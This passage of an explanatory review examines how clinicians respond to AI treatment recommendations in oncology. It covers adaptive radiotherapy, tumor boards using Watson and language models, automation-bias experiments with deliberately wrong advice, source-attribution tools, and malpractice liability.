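The most common answer also makes acceptance harder to measure. When an oncologist presents both regimens, researchers studying treatment records will count the AI's recommendation as followed if the patient picks it and as rejected if the patient picks the other, even though the oncologist did the same thing in both cases. Hantel and colleagues also point out the paradox that many of the oncologists would leave the patient to choose between the model's regimen and their own, but only 23% thought that patients should be able to explain an AI model used in treatment decisions. By comparison, 85% thought that oncologists should be able to.

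### Changing a radiation dose partway through treatment

*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) recorded clinicians' decisions about adaptive radiotherapy before and after they saw an AI's advice. Standard radiotherapy divides the total dose equally among sessions. In adaptive radiotherapy, the clinician checks partway through how the tumor and healthy tissue are responding, then raises or lowers the dose for the remaining sessions. Researchers are still studying this approach, and few clinics use it routinely.

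The AI, called ARCliDS, was trained on the records of patients who had received adaptive radiotherapy for lung or liver cancer. Physicians and residents at two US institutions looked at the scans and treatment plans of former patients, chose a dose for the remaining sessions, and rated their confidence. They then saw the dose ARCliDS recommended, along with a graph of the predicted chances of tumor control and side effects at each possible dose, and chose again.

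| | Lung cancer | Liver cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose per session, in gray | 2 | 10 |
| Decisions | 72 (9 clinicians, 8 patients) | 72 (8 clinicians, 9 patients) |
| Changed after seeing the AI's advice | 41 (57%) | 34 (47%) |
| Lowest and highest change rate of any clinician | 0% and 100% | 22% and 67% |
| Changes that raised the dose | 31 of 41 | 9 of 34 |

These change rates are higher than those in most studies of drug treatment, but a dose can change by a small amount, while switching drug regimens is usually a bigger step. For most individual clinicians and patients, Niraula and colleagues found no significant difference between the doses chosen before and after the advice. Each of these comparisons covered only eight or nine decisions, so only a large and consistent shift would have been statistically significant.

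The study doesn't report how often clinicians accepted nonstandard advice. Any adapted dose is nonstandard, but the task was to adapt the dose, so clinicians could depart from the standard in their first choice, before seeing any advice. Moving toward the AI's dose could then bring them closer to the standard dose or take them further from it. One clinician first chose 7 gray for a liver patient, then changed to 4 gray, further from the standard 10, after ARCliDS recommended 4.2.

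#### What went with acceptance

The further the AI's dose was from a clinician's first choice, the more the clinician tended to move toward it. The rank correlation was 0.53 for lung cancer and 0.60 for liver cancer (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Niraula and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI influenced the clinicians.

Part of the correlation may come from the calculation, though, because both of its quantities are differences from the clinician's first dose:

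- distance to the AI = AI's dose − first dose
- clinician's change = second dose − first dose

If a clinician's first dose for a patient is unusually high, the AI's dose will probably be lower, and so will the clinician's second dose, even if they ignore the AI and just reconsider. Both differences from the first dose will then be negative. Even three unrelated doses with the same spread would give a correlation of about 0.5 between these differences. The real doses were related, since clinicians left about half of them unchanged, so the AI probably had some influence. A comparison group that chose twice without seeing any advice would have shown how much.

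Clinicians' final doses were also closer to the AI's when they reported more trust in that recommendation, with correlations of 0.59 for lung and 0.70 for liver. They reported this trust after seeing the advice, so some may have been describing the decision they had just made. One clinician gave every lung recommendation the maximum trust score but changed no doses, perhaps because their own doses were already close enough to the AI's.

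Another clinician also left all eight lung doses unchanged, for a reason that had little to do with AI. Commenting on one patient, they wrote that several high-quality trials had shown no benefit from raising the dose, so "it's hard to have any confidence in these recommendations". The same clinician lowered a liver dose from 7 gray to 4. They accepted one nonstandard dose and rejected others from the same system, depending on what they already knew about the disease.

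The liver decision shows that a clinician can accept a departure for a clear reason that may be wrong. ARCliDS predicted almost the same chance of controlling the tumor at every dose, and the clinician commented that omitting the last two sessions should therefore be an option. Niraula and colleagues attribute these flat predictions to the training data, in which treatment had controlled the tumor in 95 of 99 patients. With only four failures to learn from, the model had little information about how low a dose would be too low, and the lower dose may have looked safe only for that reason.

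Clinicians also used the graph in other cases. Their written comments often mentioned predicted side effects, and some clinicians used the predictions to choose a dose other than the recommended one. Counting only exact matches with the recommendation would miss this influence.

#### Confidence near the standard dose

For liver cancer, clinicians were more confident in doses closer to the standard, as we would expect if they were reluctant to depart from it. The correlation between confidence and closeness to the standard dose was 0.32 before the advice and 0.48 after it. For lung cancer, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.09, and both could easily be due to chance. The lung correlation after the advice became statistically significant only when the researchers removed the two clinicians who had changed nothing. The evidence for the paper's general conclusion, that clinicians are more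 confident near standard practice, therefore comes mostly from the liver cases.

#### Whether the new doses were better

Nobody knows how the former patients would have fared with the doses the clinicians chose, so Niraula and colleagues scored each dose with a formula:

score = chance of controlling the tumor × (1 − chance of side effects)

A dose with a 90% chance of controlling the tumor and a 20% chance of side effects scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When clinicians changed a dose after seeing the advice, its score rose by an average of 0.001 for lung cancer and 0.006 for liver cancer. For lung cancer the median change was slightly negative, so more than half of the changes lowered the score. These gains are tiny, though Niraula and colleagues describe the overall result as an improvement. ARCliDS itself supplied the probabilities in the formula, so if its liver predictions are wrong at low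 doses, the scores there are wrong too.

The clinicians' first doses were also a shaky baseline, because most of the variation came from clinicians judging the same patient differently. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in doses reflects differences between patients, was about 0.10 for lung cancer and 0.12 for liver cancer before the advice. It was about 0.20 for both afterward. The clinicians seem to have agreed a little more after the advice, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure, and closer agreement does not necessarily mean better doses.

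All of these decisions concerned patients whose treatment was over. Niraula and colleagues cite a study by McIntosh and colleagues in which medical professionals were more conservative when their decisions affected current patients. Clinicians would probably accept nonstandard doses less often in a clinic.

#### Attitudes to AI in other experiments

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found little sign that doctors who are enthusiastic about AI follow its recommendations more closely than skeptics do. In this experiment, which was not about cancer, doctors chose doses of fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Some saw no recommendation, while others saw one from a peer, from an AI, or from an AI with an explanation. The doctors' attitude to AI accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how far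 their doses were from the recommended one.

The direction of the advice mattered more. When the recommended dose was higher than doctors without advice usually chose, the doctors who saw it differed more from one another, and when it was lower, they differed less. This happened whether the recommendation came from a peer or an AI, so the doctors seem to have been responding to the advice itself.

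Clinicians don't necessarily discount advice because it comes from software, either. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues asked clinicians to judge whether patients with advanced cancer were about to die, then gave them advice. The clinicians gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from another clinician. But a clinician who takes an algorithm's estimate of prognosis seriously may still be unwilling to follow an algorithm's recommendation of an unusual treatment.

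### Tumor boards that see the advice after deciding

If a tumor board records its decisions before seeing a tool's recommendations, researchers can measure how often it changes those decisions for real patients afterward. The largest such study, *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases* by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, covers patients with breast, lung, colon or rectal cancer whom the board at Manipal hospital in Bangalore discussed between 2016 and 2018. After each decision, the board looked at Watson for Oncology's recommendation and the evidence displayed with it, and changed its decision in 136 cases (13.6%).

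The board members attributed 55% of the changes, about 75 cases, to newer evidence and 30% to a better option for the individual patient. For the remaining 15%, they cited new insights from the patient's genetic and clinical features and from evolving clinical experience.

The same abstract reports that the board and Watson agreed in 92% of cases, and this is hard to reconcile with the number of changes. Agreement in 92% of 1,000 cases leaves only about 80 disagreements, which is fewer than the 136 decisions the board changed. There are at least two possible explanations:

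- **The 92% describes final decisions.** If every change was to Watson's choice, the board and Watson disagreed in 216 cases at first (80 + 136). The initial agreement was then about 78%, and the board adopted Watson's choice in 63% of the disagreements.
- **The 92% describes first decisions.** At least 56 of the changes then came in cases that already counted as agreement. This could happen if the researchers counted both of Watson's acceptable colors as a match and the board moved from a yellow option to a green one.

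The abstract doesn't make clear which explanation is right, and its figures for the four cancers don't help because they average about 90%, not 92%. The first explanation implies that the board dropped most of its disagreements with Watson after seeing the recommendations, while the second implies that many changes were between two treatments already rated acceptable by Watson.

It's also unclear how many of the new treatments were nonstandard, because Somashekhar and colleagues don't classify them by guideline. "Newer evidence" could mean a treatment that guidelines had recently added and the board had missed, in which case the change brought the board closer to the standard. It could also mean a treatment that Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors already preferred but guidelines did not yet list. The 136 changes are therefore evidence only that the board was willing to change its own plan.

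Somashekhar and colleagues call the 13.6% an "incremental advantage", which assumes that every change was an improvement. The only evidence for this is the board's own reasons for its changes. The masked panel in Bangkok found Watson's option unacceptable more often than the clinician's. If the Manipal board had made its changes in similar cases, some would probably have been for the worse.

#### Stage II colon cancer

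Doctors often disagree about whether a patient needs chemotherapy after surgery for stage II colon cancer, because the benefit is less certain than in stage III. A decision-support tool should therefore have a good chance of changing their minds. In *Can AI technology augment tumor board treatment decisions*, Chen, Sun and colleagues compared Watson's recommendations with those of the tumor board for 229 such patients in Beijing. The two agreed in 204 cases (89%). Chen and colleagues conclude that Watson could support the board's decisions, but the comparison was retrospective, so it did not measure how often doctors changed a decision after seeing Watson's recommendation.

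The disagreements show how ordinary a departure from the board's plan can be. Some arose because Watson and the board used different age limits for the chemotherapy drug oxaliplatin. Others concerned capecitabine for tumors with high microsatellite instability, a sign of deficient mismatch repair. Agreement fell to 71% for these tumors.

*AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026), a review of 29 studies, reports that AI changed about 15% of all tumor-board decisions. According to the review, only one of those studies supplied a change rate, so the figure covers only stage II colon cancer. That study, *Stage II colon cancer* (Birsin, Jeral and colleagues, 2025), compared recommendations from ChatGPT-5 with a board's decisions for 179 patients.

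The 15% appears to be half of 29.6%, the share of cases in which the board and ChatGPT-5 disagreed. According to Liu and colleagues, the board changed its recommendation in about half of those cases when it reviewed them again with the AI's output. However, the abstract by Birsin and colleagues describes a retrospective comparison and doesn't mention a second review by the board.

The numbers also make the account difficult to believe. The board and ChatGPT-5 disagreed about 53 patients, so if the board changed its decision for half of them, it made about 26 changes. Liu and colleagues write that most of these were from observation to chemotherapy, which means at least 14. But the board and ChatGPT-5 disagreed about whether to give any chemotherapy for only about 16 patients. For the other 37, they disagreed only about which drugs to use. The board would therefore have had to change its decision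 in nearly every disagreement about whether to give chemotherapy, and in only about a third of the others. This is possible, but the 15% needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about nonstandard treatment. Birsin and colleagues compared three familiar options after colon cancer surgery: observation, a fluoropyrimidine drug alone, and chemotherapy that includes oxaliplatin. A switch from one to another would be a real change for the patient, but both treatments could easily be standard.

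Liu and colleagues suggest that the changes may have corrected undertreatment, because the board adopted them. This argument has the same weakness as the one from Manipal. ChatGPT-5 tended to recommend more intensive treatment than the board, so by accepting its advice the board might have given chemotherapy to patients who didn't need it.

#### Language models at a head and neck tumor board

The head and neck tumor board at the University Medical Center in Mainz changed far fewer decisions. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026), Buhr, Müller and colleagues ran two small language models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, on an ordinary laptop so that patients' data stayed inside the hospital. The board discussed each of 17 patients as usual and reached a decision before seeing both models' recommendations.

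The board changed its recommendation for one patient (6%). Gemma-3-12b's output included an incidental CT finding that nobody had yet checked, and the board added a follow-up examination. The cancer treatment stayed the same, so the study contains no example of a board adopting a nonstandard treatment or switching to a different cancer treatment.

The board had many opportunities to change its decisions, because Gemma-3-12b put the board's preferred treatment first for only 6 of the 17 patients, and gpt-oss-20b did so for only 7. But the ethics committee allowed the board to change a decision only if a model raised a point that the board had overlooked or misjudged. The board could not adopt a reasonable alternative that it had already considered. The 6% therefore measures how often the models identified an oversight or misjudgment. With only 17 patients, the true rate could be anywhere from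 almost zero to 29%.

The board also had good reason to reject much of the advice. Its members reported potentially hazardous information in 27% of their ratings of gemma-3-12b's answers and 17% of their ratings of gpt-oss-20b's. In one case, a model treated the removal of a tissue sample during an examination as an operation that had left some of the tumor behind. In others, the models did not account for earlier radiotherapy. These are small models, and larger ones might give better advice.

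Comparing change rates between boards is therefore a poor way to judge how open-minded they were. Watson led clinicians to change 13.6% of decisions at Manipal and 5% in the Chinese breast cancer study mentioned earlier. The rate depends on how often the tool disagrees with the clinicians, how good its advice is, and whether the study's rules allow a change. It would be more useful to know how often clinicians adopted the tool's choice when they disagreed with it, with separate figures for advice that followed the guideline and advice that did not, but none of these tumor-board studies reports this.

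### Genomic tumor boards

Some tumor boards routinely recommend nonstandard treatment. Genomic tumor boards, also called molecular tumor boards, study the genetic changes in a patient's tumor and look for a drug or clinical trial that targets them. They may suggest an off-label drug that the guideline for the patient's cancer doesn't list. Liu and colleagues therefore separate them from ordinary boards, which mostly choose among established treatments.

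Liu and colleagues describe a system by Berman and colleagues that helps such a board find matches by searching the entry criteria of clinical trials and published links between mutations and drugs. It reduced the time needed to prepare cases and found suitable trials for more patients than a manual search did. However, finding suitable trials for more patients doesn't mean that more patients enter a trial.

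The usual measure of what happens after a recommendation is the implementation rate, the share of recommendations that lead to treatment. Several things can stop a treatment before the doctor's opinion matters, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that doctors distrust nonstandard advice. An invented set of 100 recommendations illustrates this.

| What happened (invented figures) | Patients |
|---|---|
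| Patient died or became too ill for the drug | 25 |
| No trial place was open, or the insurer refused to pay | 25 |
| Patient declined | 8 |
| Clinician preferred another treatment | 12 |
| Patient received the recommended treatment | 30 |

Clinicians followed 30 of the 100 recommendations. In 58 cases, the patient was not well enough for the drug, could not get it, or was unwilling to take it, so these cases don't show whether clinicians accept nonstandard advice. Of the remaining 42 patients, 30 (71%) were given the recommended treatment.

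Patients more often have trouble getting nonstandard treatment than standard treatment, because many insurers tie coverage to guideline categories. Illness also prevents treatment more often if patients come to a genomic board only after standard drugs have failed. The same clinicians could therefore implement a much smaller share of a genomic board's recommendations than of an ordinary board's, even if they respected both boards equally.

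Real records also don't separate the reasons as clearly as the table does. A clinician who doubts a recommendation may choose not to appeal an insurer's refusal, and the record will then list lack of access as the reason. Another may describe the drug so cautiously that the patient declines it. To separate these cases, researchers would need to ask clinicians when the recommendation is made whether they intend to follow it, and then record what prevented them.

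Clinical trials are also hard to classify as standard or nonstandard. City of Hope counts trial enrollment as staying on its pathway, even though the drug being studied may not appear in any guideline. Clinicians who would hesitate to prescribe such a drug on their own may be comfortable enrolling a patient in a trial, where a protocol sets the dose and monitoring. Researchers who combine trial enrollment with off-label prescribing could therefore overestimate how readily clinicians prescribe nonstandard drugs outside trials.

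The implementation rate doesn't show whether the treatment helped, either. Comparing the survival of treated and untreated patients would mislead, as in the Korean liver cancer study. In the invented example, the 25 patients who died or became too ill for treatment would all be in the untreated group. Their deaths would make the drug look effective even if it did nothing.

Random assignment avoids this bias if researchers identify the patients who have a suitable match and can obtain the drug before assigning them to matched or standard treatment. A benefit in such a trial would support the drug-matching method as a whole, but it would not show that each match was sound, because good results for a few well-supported combinations of drug and mutation could hide a lack of benefit in the rest.

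## Do clinicians catch a recommendation that is wrong?

High adherence to a tool's recommendations is good for patients only if clinicians also reject the wrong ones. In Patkar and colleagues' experiment on breast clinics, the software was always right, so a clinician who accepted everything would have scored perfectly. If a tool makes mistakes, a clinician who accepts everything will also treat patients according to its wrong recommendations.

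Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information should lead one to reject it. Clinicians may also accept wrong advice because they don't know enough to see the problem, as when a blood cancer specialist follows wrong advice about breast cancer. A breast cancer specialist who follows the same advice has probably set aside something they knew, which is automation bias.

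### Correct switches and correct refusals

When the clinician and the tool choose the same treatment, the case can't show whether the clinician would have caught a mistake. Only disagreements can, and two rates describe them:

- correct-switch rate = correct switches / cases where the clinician was wrong and the tool was right
- correct-refusal rate = correct refusals / cases where the clinician was right and the tool was wrong

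Suppose three groups of clinicians each plan treatment for 100 patients and then see the same tool's recommendations. Each patient has one right treatment. In each group, the clinicians and the tool both choose the right treatment for 70 patients and the same wrong treatment for 5. Only the tool is right for 15, and only the clinicians are right for 10.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B | Group C |
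|---|---|---|---|
| Correct switches | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Correct refusals | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Adherence | 98% | 82% | 89% |
| Patients who get the right treatment | 85 | 85 | 90 |

Group A has the highest adherence but treats no more patients correctly than group B, which keeps most of its own plans. Both groups treat more patients correctly than the 80 they would have without the tool. But group A abandons a correct treatment for 9 patients and group B for only 1, a difference that neither adherence nor the final score shows.

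*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how often physicians correctly switch to an LLM's answer and how often they correctly reject it, although not for cancer treatment. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing the answer and citations of CORA, an LLM that searches guidelines and a textbook. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They correctly switched to CORA's answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and correctly rejected it in 31 of 48 (64.6%).

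No group of physicians answered twice without CORA, so some of the gain could come from physicians reconsidering their answers. Reconsidering probably explains little of it, because in the 44 cases where the physician's first answer and CORA's recommendation were both wrong, no physician ended with the right answer.

CORA was right in 87.5% of cases, so the physicians would have scored higher if they had copied every answer, but their correct-refusal rate would then have been zero. When a tool is more accurate than its users on average, a study that reports only final accuracy will make blind acceptance look like good performance.

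Whether rates of about 64% are good enough depends on which is wrong more often, the tool or the clinician. In the dermatology study, CORA alone was right 171 times and the physician alone 48 times. In Bangkok, Watson alone had an acceptable treatment in 19 pairs and the clinician alone in 47. If the Bangkok clinicians had seen Watson's options and responded at the dermatology study's rates, they would have corrected about 12 unacceptable treatments but replaced about 17 acceptable ones with unacceptable ones, so the behavior that helped with CORA would have done net harm with Watson.

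### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

A good tool makes few mistakes, so a small study gives clinicians few chances to reject a wrong recommendation. Researchers therefore often plant errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that did this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference material. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

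Three physicians who didn't know the group assignments graded each participant's reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. They could choose whether to use ChatGPT, and about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

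These averages appear to cover all six cases. Since the advice was sound in three of them, the loss in the flawed cases was probably larger than 14 points, perhaps nearly double. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group. The scores also don't give a correct-refusal rate, because calculating one requires knowing what each physician thought before seeing the advice.

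In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. The trained physicians were still vulnerable, but untrained ones might have done worse.

#### A warning beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a two-part warning as a remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. A randomly chosen group also saw the warning. The first part gave ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, to set realistic expectations. The second rated the accuracy of each recommendation, using the average judgment of three LLMs from different model families, and displayed the rating with a colored traffic light.

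The physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or substantial. This trial used different models and physicians from the earlier trial and had no group with error-free advice, so the gain does not show that a warning recovers half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial.

The overall score also combines the flawed and the sound cases. A warning that made physicians doubt every recommendation would raise their correct-refusal rate and lower their correct-switch rate. Only separate results for the two kinds of case would show whether this warning had that effect.

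Errors may have been easier for the traffic light to flag in the trial than they would be in a hospital. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the three rating models had no particular reason to share them. But LLMs often fail on the same questions, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' guideline test. If a recommendation contains a mistake that all three models would make, the light could be green, giving the physician one more reason to accept it.

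#### Wrong suggestions in mammography

The largest effects come from an experiment on reading mammograms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for breast imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

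| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11 readers) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5 readers) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The very experienced readers had practiced for more than 15 years on average, and experience clearly helped. But that group had only five readers, so the 45.5% is a rough estimate.

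It also differs from a correct-refusal rate, because some readers would have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms without any suggestion. If the very experienced readers would have rated 80% of them correctly alone, and a wrong suggestion never led anyone to the right category, then they kept 45.5 of every 80 correct ratings, a correct-refusal rate of 57%. On the same assumptions, the inexperienced readers' rate would be 25%.

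Sánchez cautions that the error rate, 12 in 40, was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. It's hard to say which way these differences change the result. Radiologists may take more care when their reading affects a patient. But the frequent errors may also have made them more alert, in which case they would miss a larger share of the errors made by a better system.

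The direction of the error also mattered. Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion whose category was too high. If doctors treating cancer are similarly cautious, they may find it hardest to reject wrong advice to do more, such as adding chemotherapy the patient doesn't need.

#### Other kinds of bad advice

Clinicians also make these mistakes when they think the advice comes from a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Clinicians might therefore find a tumor board's wrong recommendation about as hard to refuse as a tool's.

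A tool can also mislead by leaving something out. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in England's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% with AI prompts. The study was small and deliberately included many errors. In treatment, a colon cancer tool that predates the atezolizumab recommendation would pose a similar problem, because the clinician would have to notice that the recommendation was missing.

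The format of the advice may matter too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes a randomized experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. Their diagnoses improved most when the LLM explained its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect advice. Many cancer tools also present lists, but of treatments, which may not have the same effect.

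### From diagnosis to choosing a cancer treatment

These experiments all concern diagnosis or the reading of images, where the researchers knew the right answer. But a cancer patient often has several acceptable treatments. The Bangkok panel judged 147 disagreements and found both treatments acceptable in 53 and neither acceptable in 28. The two rates would therefore apply only to the remaining 66, where just one treatment was acceptable. A study that counted every departure from a single reference treatment as a mistake would wrongly record automation bias when a clinician accepted an equally good regimen.

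A clinician can check a recommended treatment against a guideline, whereas the physicians diagnosing written cases could not check a diagnosis in the same way. A clinician who checks can easily notice a nonstandard recommendation. But one who rejects every treatment the guideline omits will reject good options as well as bad ones, and will still accept a listed treatment that the patient is too frail to tolerate.

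A wrong treatment is also hard to recognize afterward. A biopsy can reveal that a radiologist misread a mammogram, but if a patient's cancer returns after chemotherapy, it might have returned after any other regimen too. Clinicians therefore get little feedback on when to distrust a tool.

A tumor board should catch some errors if it judges the case for itself. If the treating clinician misses half of a tool's mistakes and the board misses half of those, one mistake in four would reach a patient. But if the board members have already read the same persuasive output, they may miss the same mistakes as the clinician, and the figure could approach one in two. The board in Mainz decided on each patient before it saw the models' advice. That order probably makes errors easier to spot, although Buhr and colleagues didn't compare it with showing the advice first.

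#### A simulated choice between myeloma treatments

Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) studied a decision closer to a real treatment choice in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*. They recruited 32 physicians. Half were internal medicine residents, and only three were fully trained specialists in blood diseases and cancer. The physicians considered 12 versions of a patient with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood's plasma cells, and chose between two treatments identified only as "red" and "blue".

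For each version, the physicians first saw the results of a simulated clinical trial, which always showed longer progression-free survival for red. They then saw a simulated model's predictions for the individual patient, and finally a description of how the model had been trained and tested. They chose a treatment at every stage.

In one version, the patient was too ill to have qualified for the trial, and the model predicted no survival benefit from red. After seeing this, 23 of the 32 physicians (72%) switched to blue. The physicians then learned that the model's training data included no similar patients. Their confidence fell, but only three (9%) changed their choice again. In another version, where the model also predicted more side effects with blue, nine changed their choice after learning about the same gap in the training data.

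Hussain and colleagues attribute the switches toward the model to automation bias. This is plausible, but choosing blue wasn't clearly a mistake, because the trial's results didn't apply to this patient either. Since the experiment had no right answers, it can't be used to measure how often physicians correctly reject a recommendation. A more worrying result is that physicians often rated the model as more reliable after reading how well it had performed in testing, but most couldn't explain what that testing had involved. Hospitals that rely on such descriptions to prevent misuse may be reassuring clinicians without informing them.

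### Recommendations broken into sourced claims

Developers could instead make each recommendation easier to check. Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized trial of 356 clinicians, reported in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*. "Atomic fact-checking" breaks an LLM's cancer treatment recommendation into individual claims and links each one to a guideline document. For the colon cancer patient in the earlier examples, one claim might be that the guideline lists chemotherapy plus atezolizumab for stage III tumors with deficient mismatch repair. The clinician can then check that claim without evaluating the whole plan at once.

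The clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings, or 21 each. With fact-checking, the share expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. Average trust rose by nearly one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.94), compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of explaining a recommendation. Some members of the team also worked on *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026), a study that built and validated a fact-checking method of this kind, so they had an interest in the method's success.

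In the trial's abstract, Adams and colleagues report results only for trust. They don't give the rate at which clinicians rejected wrong recommendations, or indicate whether any of the recommendations were wrong. The trial therefore supports the claim that fact-checking makes clinicians more willing to trust an LLM's advice on cancer treatment, but it doesn't establish that they become better at telling good advice from bad.

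Clinicians who trust 67% of recommendations could be trusting few or many of the wrong ones. Suppose they see 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The 67 they trust could include none of the wrong ones or all 20. If fact-checking raised trust equally for right and wrong recommendations, from about 27% to 67%, clinicians would trust about 13 of the wrong ones instead of about 5.

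There is good reason to think fact-checking would do better than this. A clinician who opens the link should see when the guideline doesn't support a claim, and a short claim takes less effort to check than a page of reasoning. But checking claims can't easily reveal what a recommendation leaves out. When a model in Split recommended nivolumab for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a clot, the danger was in what it failed to mention. Every claim in such a recommendation could be true and correctly sourced, and the treatment could still be wrong for the patient.

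Another randomized evaluation, *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, tested UroBot, a urology chatbot that displays references and previews of the source text. Increasing trust is a reasonable goal if clinicians are ignoring good advice, but it would make matters worse where they already accept recommendations too readily.

#### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

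The dermatology study suggests that sources can have both effects. Before the physicians gave their final answers, Chanda and colleagues asked them whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switches | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Correct refusals | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

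The physicians almost always kept their own right answer when no citation seemed to support the wrong one, but they gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when a citation did. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians often failed to notice when a cited passage was about the right disease and drug but didn't establish that the answer was correct. In a cancer tool, a real citation to an outdated guideline could mislead clinicians in a similar way.

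The refusal figures come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't randomly assign citation quality. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others, with or without a source. Physicians who already believed CORA's answer may also have rated the cited passage more generously. The citations may therefore have affected the correct-refusal rate less than the table suggests.

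## Is a clinician liable for accepting or rejecting a nonstandard recommendation?

If a clinician accepts a wrong recommendation or rejects a right one and the patient is harmed, the patient may sue for malpractice, usually on the grounds of negligence. The patient has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Clinicians owe this duty to everyone they treat, so the dispute is mostly about breach and causation.

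### The legal standard of care

A US court decides whether there was a breach by comparing the clinician's conduct with the legal standard of care, which is roughly what a competent clinician in the same specialty would have done with the resources available. Most states use a national standard, and some give more weight to local practice. Each side calls medical experts, and if the case goes to trial, a jury decides which experts to believe.

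Courts traditionally judged doctors' care by custom, meaning what doctors normally do, but Tobia and colleagues note that some states now use the standard of what a reasonable physician would do. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, which publishes summaries of US law that judges often consult, approved its first restatement of malpractice law. According to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), the restatement gives custom less weight and invites courts to consider evidence-based guidelines even where common practice lags behind them.

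Doctors often disagree, and the law allows for this. Under the "respectable minority" rule, a doctor is usually not liable for doing what a respectable minority of the profession would have done.

A recommendation that the guideline doesn't list can therefore still meet the legal standard. If a tool had suggested chemotherapy plus atezolizumab for stage III colon cancer with deficient mismatch repair on the day the ATOMIC results came out, an expert might have testified that competent oncologists were already prescribing it. Conversely, the drugs Watson suggested for the breast cancer patient in Bangkok were a standard treatment for her tumor, but a doctor who gave them to someone too ill to tolerate them might well have breached the standard of care.

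Causation is often hard to prove in cancer cases because the disease can progress under any treatment. The patient normally has to show that the breach more probably than not caused the harm. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 40 of 100 patients would die within five years on the right treatment and 55 of 100 on the wrong one, and that everyone who would survive on the wrong treatment would also survive on the right one. The error would then cause 15 of the 55 deaths, or 27%. The family of any one patient who died would therefore be unable to show that the error more probably than not caused the death.

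A family relying on these statistics alone could succeed only if the wrong treatment more than doubled the risk of death. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes an English case about oral contraceptives in which the court considered such a "doubling of the risk" test. Some US states reduce this problem by compensating patients for a lost chance of survival.

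### Eight combinations of advice, accuracy and response

In 2019 the law scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen worked through the possibilities in a short article in the medical journal JAMA, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. The ovarian cancer story described earlier is based on their example. The AI recommends a standard or nonstandard dose, the recommendation is right or wrong for the patient, and the doctor accepts or rejects it. A doctor who rejects the standard dose gives the nonstandard one, and vice versa.

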